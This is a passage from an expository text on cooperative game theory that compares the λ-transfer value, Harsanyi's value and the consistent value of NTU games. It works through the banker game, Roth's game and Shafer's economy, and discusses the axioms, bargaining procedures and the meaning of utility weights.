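In the banker game, the λ-transfer value gives the banker nothing because the λ-game does not reflect how much parties 1 and 2 would lose in dividing what they earn. Harsanyi's value and the consistent value of Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen take this loss into account, and the banker collects a fee under both. All three values equal the Shapley value when the parties can make side payments and Nash's solution when there are only two parties.

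### Equal dividends in every coalition

Harsanyi's construction builds a party's payoff out of dividends, one from every coalition the party belongs to. For trial weights λ, it has four steps:

1. Pay each party, as its first dividend, the most it can secure alone.
2. Go on to the pairs, then the triples, and so on. For each coalition S, add up what its members have already received from the smaller coalitions inside S.
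3. Pay every member of S one more dividend. These dividends must be equal after multiplying by the members' weights, and they must bring the members' totals exactly to the frontier of V(S).
4. Once the grand coalition has paid its dividend, check whether the totals maximise the weighted sum over V(N). If they don't, change the weights and start again.

If wᵢ(T) is party i's dividend from coalition T, its total in coalition S is

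uᵢ(S) = Σ wᵢ(T), summed over the coalitions T inside S that contain i,

and λᵢwᵢ(T) is the same for every member of T. Samet (1985), in *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions*, treats equal dividends as an egalitarian requirement and step 4 as a utilitarian one.

A dividend can be negative. In the voting example with side payments, parties 1 and 2 can pay themselves 10 each, and each of the other pairs can pay its members 7.5 each. These dividends add up to 50, but the three parties together have only 20, so the grand coalition's dividend is −10 each. The parties' total dividends are 7.5, 7.5 and 5, which is the Shapley value. Harsanyi's value always equals the Shapley value in TU games. When parties arrive in random order, a coalition's joint dividend becomes available when its last member arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last, so averaging over the orders splits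 every dividend equally.

In the banker game at equal weights, a party alone gets 0. If parties 1 and 2 each take d, party 1 has to give up 4d to deliver party 2's share, so 5d = 1 and each gets a dividend of 1/5. The pairs that include the banker produce no dividends. The grand coalition can divide 1, and the earlier dividends account for 2/5 of it, so each of the three parties gets 1/5 from the remaining 3/5. The outcome is (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). It passes step 4 because every point on the frontier of V(N) has the same unweighted total.

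Harsanyi's value can differ from the λ-transfer value only if some smaller coalition must give up weighted utility to give its members equal dividends. In the first ball example, parties 1 and 2 have equal weights and can split their 1 evenly without reducing the total, so Harsanyi's value is again (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). In the banker game, an even split reduces the pair's total from 1 to 2/5.

They also differ in the voting example without money. At the weights (1, 1, 4/3), every pair is worth 20 in the λ-game. Parties 1 and 2 can share their 20 equally by choosing x. Parties 1 and 3 reach 20 only by choosing y, which gives everything to party 3, and if they equalize their weighted payoffs, each gets only 6⅔ in weighted terms. Harsanyi's value reflects this difference by selecting y with probability 2/9 instead of 1/3, so the payoffs are (7.78, 7.78, 3.33) instead of (6.67, 6.67, 5).

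### Balanced contributions

Myerson, in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, replaces the dividends with a condition on pairs of parties. Party j's contribution to party i in a coalition S is the amount i would lose if j dropped out. For every coalition and every two of its members, the weighted contributions must balance:

λᵢ[uᵢ(S) − uᵢ(S∖j)] = λⱼ[uⱼ(S) − uⱼ(S∖i)],

where S∖j is S without j. Harsanyi's payoffs satisfy this because, when j leaves, i loses exactly its dividends from the coalitions that contain both of them, and each of those coalitions pays i and j the same weighted amount. No other payoffs on the coalitions' frontiers satisfy it, since the equations determine the payoffs in every pair from what the parties get alone, then those in every triple, and so on. In the banker game, the banker raises party 1's payoff from 1/5 to 2/5, and party 1 raises the banker's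 from 0 to 1/5.

Myerson derives the condition by treating negotiation as a collection of conferences, each attended by two or more parties. A rule that assigns payoffs to every possible collection is fair if each conference benefits all its members equally in weighted utility. Myerson proves that, for any positive weights, exactly one fair rule takes every connected group to the frontier of what it can achieve, even if the feasible sets are not convex. When all the conferences take place, this rule gives Harsanyi's payoffs.

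Myerson also proves that nobody loses by attending a conference, provided that groups never lose options by merging. In the voting example, this explains why party 2 might accept 7.78 when it could get 10 in a pact with party 1. If party 2 refuses to meet party 3 while party 1 still meets both, the fair payoffs become (10, 3.33, 0), and party 2 loses 4.44. Myerson makes the same argument about a similar game of Alvin Roth's. The argument shows only that neither party 1 nor party 2 wants to be the first to shut party 3 out. Both would gain by breaking off together, so the outcome is still outside the core.

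*Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025) extends the balanced contributions condition to games where a coalition's earnings depend on how outsiders organise themselves, and uses it to characterise a value for those games. The result applies only to parties who can make side payments.

Existence takes somewhat more than it did for the λ-transfer value. Every coalition needs free disposal, since two parties who can only choose between (3, 1) and (1, 3) can't pay themselves equal amounts unless one of them can throw utility away. V(N) must be convex, as before. Salamanca lists two further conditions:

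- The frontier of V(N) has no level stretches, which rules out zero weights.
- V(N) consists of a compact set of payoffs extended in the directions of a convex cone. The weights at which the weighted sum has a finite maximum then form a compact, convex set, which the fixed-point argument needs.

These conditions guarantee a Harsanyi value, but a game can have one without meeting them. The voting example has level stretches but still has a Harsanyi value with positive weights.

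### The consistent value

Maschler and Owen, in papers from 1989 and 1992, generalised the other description of the Shapley value, the average over orders of arrival. Each party takes as much as it can when it arrives, while those already there keep what they have. In the banker game this gives:

| Order of arrival | Party 1 | Party 2 | Banker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, banker | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1, banker, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
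| 2, 1, banker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, banker, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Banker, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Banker, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

In the first order, party 2 claims everything that party 1 earns with its help, but three quarters of it is lost in transfer. The banker then arrives, prevents the loss and keeps the 3/4 it saves. In the third order, party 1 keeps the money, so there is no loss for the banker to prevent.

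Averaging over orders works directly if all the frontiers are flat. When they are curved, the average can fall short of the frontier, so Maschler and Owen look for a separate list of weights for each coalition. Each list defines a flat surface that touches the coalition's frontier. They compute the averages as if these surfaces were the frontiers, and the result is a consistent value if every coalition's average lies where its surface touches its frontier. For parties 1 and 2 in the banker game, the weights are in the ratio 1:4 and the payoffs are (1/2, 1/8), the pair's Nash solution.

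The consistent value also balances contributions, but only in total. To see why, consider who arrives last. Party i is last in one order out of n, and then takes whatever remains. If party j is last, i gets on average what it would get in the coalition without j. Writing this out and rearranging gives

Σ λᵢ[uᵢ(N) − uᵢ(N∖j)] = Σ λⱼ[uⱼ(N) − uⱼ(N∖i)],

with both sums over the parties j other than i. Under the consistent value, the banker adds nothing to party 1, who would get 1/2 anyway, and adds 1/4 to party 2. Each of them adds 1/8 to the banker. The totals match, although the contributions within each pair don't.

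### One list of weights, three divisions

Hart (2004), in *A Comparison of Non-Transferable Utility Values*, compares all three values in one simple example. The banker game makes a good one because the values part over a single question, what parties 1 and 2 have without the banker:

| | Outcome for all three parties | What parties 1 and 2 have without the banker |
|---|---|---|
| λ-transfer value | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | A total of 1, whoever holds it |
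| Harsanyi's value | (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 1/5 each |
| Consistent value | (1/2, 3/8, 1/8) | 1/2 for party 1 and 1/8 for party 2 |

In *Decentralized multilateral bargaining*, Ju and Vidal-Puga trace the differences among the three values to exchange rates and procedure. The λ-transfer value applies the grand coalition's rates inside every group, so it treats the pair's option (1, 0) as if the parties could share it without loss. Harsanyi's value and the consistent value let the rates vary from group to group. These two differ in procedure, since Harsanyi's value uses dividends and the consistent value uses orders of arrival.

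The λ-transfer value therefore rewards adding to a group's total, while Harsanyi's value also rewards making a larger equal division possible. The banker raises the total that can be divided equally from 2/5 to 1, and Harsanyi's value gives the banker a third of the increase. The consistent value rewards the banker only for the orders in which someone needs a transfer. It also gives party 1 more than party 2, because party 1 receives the money first.

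The gap between the values grows with the loss. If party 1 has to give up L units for each unit that reaches party 2, the banker's fee is (L − 1)/(3L + 3) under Harsanyi's value and (L − 1)/(6L) under the consistent value:

| Units given up per unit delivered | λ-transfer value | Consistent value | Harsanyi's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/5 |
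| Very many | 0 | Almost 1/6 | Almost 1/3 |

The last row is a problem for Harsanyi's value too. Parties 1 and 2 can hardly share anything without the banker, so the construction assigns the pair almost nothing, although party 1 could get 1 without making party 2 worse off. If sharing is completely impossible, their payoffs are (0, 0), which is efficient only in the weak sense that the two can't both gain. Myerson concedes that fair payoffs can have this defect, but replies that it isn't robust. If any transfer is possible, however wasteful, the pair's payoffs are fully efficient and hardly differ from (0, 0). This answers the technical objection but doesn't explain why party 1 would agree to measure its bargaining position by an equal split.

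All three outcomes in the banker game have the weights (1, 1, 1), so choosing the weights does not determine the division. On a curved frontier such as the ball, each outcome has its own weights, so rules that select different divisions also select different weights.

### The same axioms for two values

Aumann's axioms for the λ-transfer value, published in 1985, look the same as those in Hart (1985), *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution*. Hart lists six in a later survey:

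- Every game in the class has at least one acceptable outcome.
- Acceptable outcomes are efficient.
- If a party changes its unit of utility, its acceptable payoffs change in proportion.
- If x is acceptable in game V and y in game W, then x + y is acceptable in the game V + W, as long as it is efficient there. (Each coalition's options in V + W are the sums of its options in V and W.)
- An acceptable outcome remains acceptable when other options disappear.
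- If a coalition can share a fixed sum when all its members cooperate, and nobody can earn anything otherwise, its members split the sum equally.

Aumann defines an outcome as one list of payoffs for the grand coalition, while Hart defines it as a list for every coalition. Hart's solution to the banker game therefore includes what parties 1 and 2 would get without the banker. "Efficient" in the fourth axiom and "remains available" in the fifth apply to every coalition's payoffs in Hart's version, but only to the grand coalition's in Aumann's. Aumann's fifth axiom also allows only the grand coalition to lose options.

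The banker game shows how this changes the answer. We can combine it with a game in which every group can make side payments but has nothing to share, so everyone's acceptable payoff is 0. In the combined game, parties 1 and 2 can divide their payoff of 1 freely. The grand coalition could already do so, and its efficient outcomes remain efficient. By the fourth axiom, Aumann's solution to the banker game must therefore be acceptable in the combined game. The combined game is a TU game, for which the axioms allow only the Shapley value, (1/2, 1/2, 0).

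Hart cannot take this step directly because of the pair's own payoffs. Any division that gives party 2 something adds up to less than 1, so it is no longer efficient once the pair can make free transfers. The fifth axiom gets around this by letting the analyst delete all the pair's options except its listed payoffs and anything below them, and only then add side payments. In the resulting TU game, the pair is worth the sum of its listed payoffs and must split that sum equally. The only equal split on its original frontier is (1/5, 1/5), so the pair is worth 2/5 instead of 1, and the Shapley value for all three parties is (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). Samet gives the general form of this argument.

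Both theorems require V(N) to have a smooth frontier. Samet proves that some of the axioms contradict one another if corners are allowed, and a case with two parties shows why:

1. Suppose each party can get at most 1. The outcome (1, 1) is acceptable, because it would be acceptable if they could divide 2 freely, and losing other options doesn't matter.
2. Now take a second game with the frontier x₁ + 3x₂ = 4. This is the free division of 2 in different units, so its solution is (2, 2/3).
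3. The two games added together have the frontier x₁ + 3x₂ = 8. By the fourth axiom, (1, 1) + (2, 2/3) = (3, 5/3) is acceptable.
4. But the combined game is also the second game with every payoff doubled, and its only acceptable outcome is (4, 4/3).

The problem arises at the corner (1, 1), which fits any weights. Samet drops the axiom about changing units and replaces the one guaranteeing an acceptable outcome. With these changes, the axioms lead to a solution that Ehud Kalai and Samet had already proposed, which assigns equal dividends at weights fixed in advance and omits step 4. Samet suggests that a game can determine its own weights only when the rates of exchange on the grand coalition's frontier are unambiguous. Otherwise, someone has to supply them from outside. This seriously limits attempts to derive weights from bargaining positions, because indivisible choices often put corners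 where the solution lies.

De Clippel, Peters and Zank (2004), in *Axiomatizing the Harsanyi Solution, the Symmetric Egalitarian Solution, and the Consistent Solution*, confirm that Hart's theorem depends on such regularity conditions. They also characterise the consistent value, using an axiom about random dictators. Each member of a coalition is equally likely to be the dictator, who chooses for everyone but must leave the others what they would have without the dictator. If the average of the dictators' choices is efficient, it must be the solution. In the banker game, this procedure again gives the averages over orders of arrival.

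### Bargaining round by round

Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and Value* (1996) starts from a bargaining procedure instead of axioms. In each round, a randomly chosen party proposes payoffs for everyone still bargaining. If everyone accepts, the bargaining ends. If anyone refuses, the proposer faces a small risk of permanent exclusion, and the remaining parties continue. In equilibria where the parties' behaviour doesn't depend on earlier rounds, the average payoffs approach a consistent value as the risk of exclusion shrinks to zero.

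Suppose the risk is 10 per cent and an excluded party gets 0. In the banker game, each party accepts an offer equal to what it would expect after a refusal. When the banker proposes, party 2 expects 0.9 × 3/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.35 from refusing, since it would get 1/8 on average if the banker had to leave. The proposals are:

| Proposer | Party 1 | Party 2 | Banker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 0.550 | 0.3375 | 0.1125 |
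| Party 2 | 0.450 | 0.4375 | 0.1125 |
| Banker | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.150 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Because the relevant frontiers are flat, the averages here equal the consistent value exactly, not just in the limit.

Hart and Mas-Colell also prove that, within a certain class of variations on this procedure, any that produces the Shapley value in TU games must produce the consistent value in NTU games. In *The Procedural Value*, de Clippel (2002) studies a procedure outside this class, which allows each group a fixed number of rounds and excludes the proposer only after the last refusal. As the number of rounds grows, this procedure also leads to the Shapley value in TU games, but on curved frontiers it can lead to a solution other than the consistent value. With two parties, it leads to a solution that Howard Raiffa had proposed. Starting from the disagreement point, Raiffa averages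 the best outcome for each party that leaves the other no worse off, takes the average as the new starting point, and repeats. If two parties can reach any non-negative payoffs with x₁² + x₂ ≤ 1 and get 0 without agreement, Raiffa's solution is about (0.608, 0.630), while Nash's is about (0.577, 0.667).

Ju and Vidal-Puga support the λ-transfer value with a different procedure, in which nobody ever has to leave. The parties speak in random order, and a proposal specifies payoffs for every coalition, including those that would form if the talks failed. Each new speaker either joins a group that has already agreed on a proposal or makes a new proposal. If the parties end in separate groups, the whole process usually starts again, but with a small probability each group has to accept the payoffs in its own proposal. As that probability approaches zero, the expected payoffs approach a λ-transfer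 value. Ju and Vidal-Puga list a similar foundation for Harsanyi's value as an open question.

So a bargaining model can support either value, depending on what happens after a refusal. Hart and Mas-Colell (2010), in *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, study parties who commit to threats, and find that V(S), the usual description of what each coalition can achieve, may contain too little information even in standard exchange economies.

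### Large economies

With many parties, the λ-transfer value has an advantage. Hart describes the principle that, in perfectly competitive economies, every λ-transfer value is a competitive outcome, and every competitive outcome is a λ-transfer value if the economy is smooth enough. The second claim holds because, in a random order, the parties who arrive before party i are almost always a representative sample of the whole economy. When i joins them, the group gains i's weighted utility but has to supply the goods i wants beyond those i brings. At competitive prices, the goods i takes cost as much as the goods i supplies, so i's contribution is just its weighted utility, as Shapley's test requires.

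Harsanyi's value need not coincide with competitive equilibrium. In 1983 Haruo Imai derived a similar principle for it, but Hart notes that Imai assumed only representative samples matter. In *Harsanyi Values of Large Economies*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) then constructed a smooth economy with a single competitive equilibrium that isn't among its Harsanyi outcomes. Small changes to the economy don't remove the discrepancy, so Imai's assumption can't hold in general.

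This is a strong objection to using Harsanyi's value as a theory of markets. It matters much less for ten organisations sharing one decision, where no party is negligible and an unrepresentative group of three may be able to leave.

### The case for each value

The λ-transfer value is also the easiest of the three to compute, because each coalition enters as a single number. But that number can depend on options nobody would use. In the banker game, party 1's payoff in the pair can't exceed 1. Without that cap, the condition x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1 would let party 1 gain four units for every unit party 2 gave up. At equal weights the pair could then raise its total without limit, and the λ-transfer value would not exist. The other two values would not change. Yu (2021), in *Hyperplane games, prize games and NTU values*, studies this problem in games where every frontier is flat. Yu truncates the feasible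 sets before applying the λ-transfer value, which solves the problem but requires a decision about where to truncate. The paper gives axioms for both the resulting value and the consistent value.

Harsanyi's value is more persuasive when a coalition's threat depends on its members agreeing how to share the proceeds. Salamanca extends it to parties with private information and describes the corresponding difference there as one of credibility, since every coalition's threat has to be equitable, not only the final agreement. Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, finds that Harsanyi's value also gives more intuitive outcomes in Roth's and Shafer's examples. Its weakness is the equal split, which each coalition must make at weights taken from the grand coalition's frontier, even if those weights are unrelated to what the coalition's own members can exchange.

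The consistent value avoids that problem by giving every coalition its own weights, and it is supported by a worked-out bargaining model. For an analyst who believes that breakaway groups would bargain much as the whole group does, it seems the best supported of the three. It requires more computation, because it needs a list of weights for every coalition instead of one for all of them. Someone who has to maximise a single weighted sum could use only the grand coalition's list.

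## Examples in which the λ-transfer value looks wrong

Much of the case against the λ-transfer value comes from two small examples, one by Alvin Roth and one by Wayne Shafer, published in the same issue of *Econometrica* in March 1980. In Roth's game, the value gives a third of the total to a party whom the other two have every reason to leave out. In Shafer's economy, it gives goods to a party who owns nothing and has nothing to offer. Only the problem in Shafer's example can be fixed within Shapley's own definition.

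### Roth's game

No party can get anything alone, but any two can make a deal. The number p is between 0 and 1/2:

| Deal between | Party 1 gets | Party 2 gets | Party 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | p | 0 | 1 − p |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | p | 1 − p |

All three parties together can choose any lottery over the three deals. They can't make side payments, so party 3 can't offer a partner more than p, however large its own share. Since 1/2 is more than p, parties 1 and 2 both do best by dealing with each other, and party 3 can't stop them. Roth (1980) argued in *Values for Games without Sidepayments* that the leading solutions seem inconsistent with rational play in games like this.

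At equal weights, each deal and the grand coalition are worth 1, and a party alone is worth 0. The three parties are symmetric in the λ-game, so each has a Shapley share of 1/3. A lottery over the deals can give these payoffs if it picks a deal that includes party 3 with probability 1/(3(1 − p)). With p = 1/4, it picks the deal between parties 1 and 2 with probability 5/9 and each of the other two with probability 2/9.

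No other weights give a λ-transfer value. If party 3's weight is lower than the other two's, the weighted sum is largest at the first deal, which gives party 3 nothing, but its Shapley share is positive. If its weight is higher, maximizing the weighted sum gives it more than its Shapley share. Unequal weights for parties 1 and 2 also fail. Equal thirds is therefore the only λ-transfer value, whatever p is.

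Parties 1 and 2 can get 1/2 each without party 3, so equal thirds is not in the core. The only efficient outcome in the core is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which is also in the inner core. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the inequality for parties 1 and 3 is

1/2 ≥ p + λ₃(1 − p), or λ₃ ≤ (1/2 − p)/(1 − p).

At p = 1/4, any positive λ₃ up to 1/3 satisfies the stability test. The fairness test requires λ₃ = 1, so no list of weights satisfies both. A decision-maker who uses the stable weights will choose the first deal. All three deals tie under the fair weights, so a decision-maker who uses those needs some other way to choose the lottery.

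### The other values in the same game

To find Harsanyi's value, start with the dividends at equal weights. Parties 1 and 2 can pay themselves 1/2 each. Parties 1 and 3 can pay themselves at most p each if the payments have to be equal, which wastes part of what party 3 could have had, and the same goes for parties 2 and 3. These dividends come to 1/2 + p for each of parties 1 and 2 and 2p for party 3, a total of 1 + 4p. The grand coalition has only 1 to share, so it takes back 4p/3 from each party. The result is

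(1/2 − p/3, 1/2 − p/3, 2p/3).

A lottery can deliver this too, and it maximises the unweighted sum because all the deals do.

Under the consistent value, each pair keeps its own deal, because that deal is the pair's Nash solution. Each pair's payoffs already total 1, so the player who arrives last adds nothing. Each player is equally likely to arrive last, so each of the three deals has probability 1/3, and the payoffs are (1/6 + p/3, 1/6 + p/3, 2(1 − p)/3).

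| | Payoffs at p = 0.25 | Payoffs at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| λ-transfer value | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Harsanyi's value | 0.417, 0.417, 0.167 | 0.497, 0.497, 0.007 |
| Consistent value | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.66 |
| Inner core | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The consistent value does worst here. At p = 0.01, party 3 can offer a partner almost nothing, yet it gets almost two thirds of the total. This happens because Hart and Mas-Colell's bargaining procedure may exclude a party whose proposal is refused, but gives parties 1 and 2 no way to leave together. Whenever one of them is excluded, the other has to deal with party 3 on party 3's terms. The procedure is therefore a weaker argument for the consistent value, at least when parties can leave in pairs.

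In his abstract, Roth criticizes Harsanyi's solution along with Shapley's and calls the results of both "highly counter-intuitive". Hart worked out the Harsanyi solutions for Roth's and Shafer's examples and concluded that the difficulties "disappear". Roth and Hart apply different standards. Roth asks whether rational parties would accept the outcome. By that standard Harsanyi's value fails for every p, because parties 1 and 2 would each gain p/3 by leaving. Hart asks whether the outcome matches what one would intuitively expect, and by that standard Harsanyi's value does much better than the λ-transfer value. Party 3's payoff shrinks as its offer gets worse, and at p = 0.01 parties 1 and 2 each give up only about 0.003, compared with 0.167 under the λ-transfer value. But at p = 0.49 Harsanyi's value is almost equal thirds, so "disappear" is too strong for Roth's game.

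As in the voting example, Myerson's conference argument applies only to refusals by a single party. If party 2 alone shut out party 3, it would lose 2p/3, but parties 1 and 2 would each gain if they shut out party 3 together.

### A payment for owning nothing

Shafer's economy is the earlier example with two goods, but without party 4. Parties 1 and 2 own one unit of one good each, and party 3 owns nothing. In general form, a party who consumes a of one good and b of the other has utility

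(½aʳ + ½bʳ)^(1/r),

where r measures how easily one good replaces the other for that party. At r = 1 the goods are perfect substitutes. Party 3 has a higher r than the owners.

The earlier numbers correspond to r = 1 for party 3 and r = 1/2 for the owners, so a unit of one good on its own is worth 1/2 to party 3 and 1/4 to an owner. At equal weights, party 3 adds 1/4 when it arrives second and nothing otherwise. It arrives second in two of the six orders, so its Shapley share is 1/12. Each owner's share is 11/24, and these payoffs are feasible.

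The owners don't need party 3 for anything. If they trade with each other, they can have 1/2 each, so the outcome is not in the core. Scafuri and Yannelis give the payment for any values of r, writing r₃ for party 3's and r for the owners':

⅓ [ (1/2)^(1/r₃) − (1/2)^(1/r) ].

If r₃ stays at 1, the payment approaches 1/6 as the owners' r falls towards zero. So party 3 gets more when a single good is less useful to its owner, even though the owners then need each other more and need party 3 no more than before.

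The payment comes from a deal that no owner would make. In the λ-game, parties 1 and 3 are together worth 1/2, which they can reach only if party 1 gives away its entire good for nothing. Alone, party 1 would have 1/4. The deal counts as an improvement because the λ-game allows party 3 to repay party 1 in weighted utility, but party 3 has no means of doing that. Roth's game has a different defect. There, party 1 would get p from a deal with party 3 and 0 alone, so party 3 offers a real alternative, though not a good one.

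Harsanyi's value avoids the difficulty in Shafer's economy. Parties 1 and 3 have no gain to share, so their dividend is zero, and so is the dividend for parties 2 and 3. The outcome is (1/2, 1/2, 0), the same as in competitive equilibrium when the goods have equal prices. The consistent value gives the same payoffs.

A user can also avoid the difficulty without changing the solution concept. If the owners' weights stay at 1 and party 3's is lowered to 1/2 or less, party 3 adds nothing to any group, and the Shapley shares are (1/2, 1/2, 0), which the owners can reach by trading. This is a second λ-transfer value of the same economy, and it is also in the inner core at the same weights. Shafer's example therefore shows that some λ-transfer values are unreasonable, but not that a user has to accept one. A user could compute several and keep only those that pass the stability test. This fails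 in Roth's game, where equal thirds is the only λ-transfer value.

### Identical parties with different payoffs

The low weight that repairs Shafer's economy can also be unfair. In the four-party example, where party 3 has a twin, a weight of zero for one twin leaves it with nothing while the other gets 1/12. Scafuri and Yannelis show that any positive weight below

(1/2)^(1/r − 1/r₃)

has the same effect. With r₃ = 1 and r = 1/2, the limit is 1/2.

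The twins' combined payoff is 1/12 whether both have weight 1 or one has a weight below 1/2, so the unequal weights only affect which twin receives it.

A twin with a weight between 1/2 and 1 fails the test, because its Shapley share is positive but the weighted sum gives it nothing, since the other twin has a larger weight. The usual correction then raises its weight. Below 1/2 no correction occurs, so an analyst who starts with a low guess for one twin, perhaps because of a data error, will get no sign that anything is wrong.

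Scafuri and Yannelis conclude that no symmetry axiom is possible if the game itself determines the weights. Aumann (1987) responded to their paper in *Value, Symmetry, and Equal Treatment*. Symmetry can mean that exchanging two parties' names exchanges their payoffs throughout the list of acceptable outcomes. The λ-transfer value has this property, because for every outcome that favours one twin there is another that favours the other. The example instead violates equal treatment, which requires identical parties to get the same payoff within each outcome. An organisation that gets nothing in the chosen outcome is unlikely to be satisfied because another acceptable outcome would have given its twin nothing.

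The example also affects the argument from large economies. Scafuri and Yannelis note that earlier theorems, which show that λ-transfer values approach competitive outcomes as the number of parties grows, require symmetry. They leave open whether the unequal treatment disappears in large economies and whether the theorems hold without symmetry.

### The dispute over Roth's example

John Harsanyi replied to Roth in a one-page note in the same issue, *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"* (1980). He argued that cooperative solution concepts in general often run into difficulties of this kind, and recommended analysing such games with noncooperative bargaining models, which specify who can make which offer and when. The advice is sound, but it doesn't settle Roth's example, because someone still has to decide which bargaining procedure resembles the actual negotiation,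 and different procedures give different results. A procedure that lets parties 1 and 2 sign a contract before party 3 speaks will lead to (1/2, 1/2, 0), whereas the procedure of Hart and Mas-Colell gives party 3 more than Shapley's rule does.

Robert Aumann defended the λ-transfer value against both Roth and Shafer in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985). The exchange had begun well before it reached a journal, since Roth's *Some further thoughts on the NTU value and related matters* (1981) was already a reply to Aumann.

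In his work on the axioms, Aumann describes the λ-transfer value as a reasonable compromise given everyone's alternatives, and contrasts this with outcomes that are themselves stable, such as those in the core. He deliberately avoids the word "fair" because of its ethical connotations. Interpreting the value as a compromise is consistent with parties 1 and 2 being able to do better alone, but it needs an explanation of why they would then settle for one.

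One possible explanation is that parties 1 and 2 can't be sure of each other. Suppose party 3 has just offered party 1 the deal worth p. If party 1 refuses, it gets 1/2 if party 2 is still available, and nothing if party 2 has accepted a similar offer from party 3. Refusing is worthwhile only if the chance that party 2 is still available is at least 2p. At p = 0.49, party 1 has to be at least 98 per cent sure. It would be risking 0.49 to gain 0.01, so a cautious party might well accept. At p = 0.01, a 2 per cent chance is enough, so party 1 seems very unlikely to accept.

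By this argument, party 3 has real bargaining power when p is close to 1/2 and very little when p is close to zero, but the λ-transfer value is equal thirds in both cases. Harsanyi's value changes with p in the way the argument suggests. Equal thirds also don't match the average outcome when each of the three pairs is equally likely to meet first. Party 3 would then average 2(1 − p)/3, which is more than a third for every p below 1/2.

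Aumann's axioms help locate the disagreement. One of the best known, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires an acceptable outcome to stay acceptable when the grand coalition loses other options. Aumann finds this axiom unconvincing if the value is an average of possible outcomes, but compelling if the value is a group decision. He illustrates the second case with a committee that had agreed which of three candidates to invite as a speaker. Aumann then remembered that one of the other two could not have come, and suggested reopening the discussion. The other members, including one who had recently criticised the axiom in public, took this as a joke.

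Giving up that axiom would not help a critic of equal thirds. Aumann proves that any rule that satisfies the remaining axioms selects only λ-transfer values. Roth's game itself violates his technical conditions, because its feasible set has corners and level stretches, but a small change fixes this. Let the three parties divide 1 freely when all of them agree, and leave the pairs' deals as they are. Equal thirds is still the only λ-transfer value, so any rule that satisfies the remaining axioms must select it, and parties 1 and 2 can still do better alone. (The inner core becomes empty, because the flat frontier now allows only equal weights.)

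The axiom to question is additivity. As with the banker game, one can add to Roth's game a game in which every group can make side payments but has nothing to share. In the combined game, party 3 can offer party 1 a payoff of 0.6 and keep 0.4. Parties 1 and 2 can safely ignore party 3 in Roth's game only because it cannot make that offer there. Aumann motivates additivity with a coin toss between two games. He argues that a compromise that is reasonable in both should be reasonable before the toss, "unless the players can use the uncertainty to their mutual advantage". But the formal axiom makes an exception only when the grand coalition gains an advantage. Here the grand coalition gains nothing, so the axiom applies even though the pairs gain new options.

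Roth (1986) replied to Aumann in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, and Aumann (1986) published a rejoinder under the same title in the same issue. Hart wrote in a later survey that the truth, if there is such a thing, lies "somewhere in between". He also suggested that the debate may have prompted the axiomatic work on both values.

Roth seems to have the better argument when parties can make binding agreements in pairs. The cooperative model assumes that any group can carry out the options in its feasible set, and anyone who defends the value by saying that parties 1 and 2 may fail to find each other has dropped that assumption. Aumann's position is stronger when an arbitrator imposes the outcome and no group can leave. Even then, the arbitrator has to explain why party 3 gets a third regardless of p.

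### What the weights compare

The examples give several reasons to doubt Shapley's description of the weights as comparisons of utility between people that are "implicit in the solution". If that description were literally true, the method would derive these comparisons from preferences and feasible sets, and so answer one of the oldest problems in welfare economics.

In Roth's game with p = 1/4, a unit of party 3's utility counts as much as a unit of party 1's under the fairness test, but at most a third as much under the stability test. Both calculations use the same people, preferences and utility scales. The weights therefore can't measure how much something matters to party 3, because that doesn't depend on which rule the analyst prefers.

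The twins illustrate the same point within a single rule. They have the same tastes and own the same things, yet a solution can give one ten times the weight of the other. Rejecting the unequal solutions as mistakes and accepting only the equal one as the true comparison relies on the analyst's own judgement that identical people should count equally, which is not part of the game.

Options that nobody uses can also change the weights. In the first ball example, party 3's weight was half of the others' only because parties 1 and 2 could have left. Their option to leave did not make party 3 want its payoff any less. Shapley argues that bargaining reveals how badly each side wants something, but he seems to conflate caring little about the outcome with having no alternative. A party may accept poor terms for either reason, and the weights do not distinguish the two.

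The weights do describe the rate at which the parties can trade utility at the chosen outcome. If the parties to Roth's game move one percentage point of probability from the first deal to the deals with party 3, party 3 gains 0.01 × (1 − p) and the other two together lose the same amount. Equal weights express this one-for-one rate. The rate comes from the available deals and needn't match anyone's view of whose gain matters more.

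Even if we interpret the weights as Shapley did, we can use them only to compare gains and losses, not levels of welfare. Adding a constant to a party's utility in every outcome leaves its weight unchanged, so the weights can't show who is worse off. A decision-maker who wants to favour the worst-off party needs other information.

*The Problem of “Utility Weights” in Group Preference Aggregation* distinguishes hypothetical from operational comparisons between people and relates the weights in a group decision to the bargaining theory of Nash and Harsanyi. The λ-weights are operational in the everyday sense, because an arbitrator can use them to carry out a particular compromise. That is a good reason to record them, but it doesn't justify reusing them in a different decision, where the available trades and the parties' alternatives may have changed.

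### Checks before using the weights

Most of these problems leave traces in the calculation, and a user can look for them before adopting any weights:

- Compare each group's options with its members' payoffs under the proposed outcome. In Roth's game, parties 1 and 2 get 1/3 each and could have 1/2. This check needs no weights, so a failure doesn't depend on any imaginary transfer.
- For every group, record which option produces the largest weighted sum, as well as the sum itself. If a member would get less from that option than it could get alone, the group would not choose it without a side payment. In Shafer's economy, party 1 would fall from 1/4 to 0. A large Shapley share that depends mainly on such options deserves suspicion.
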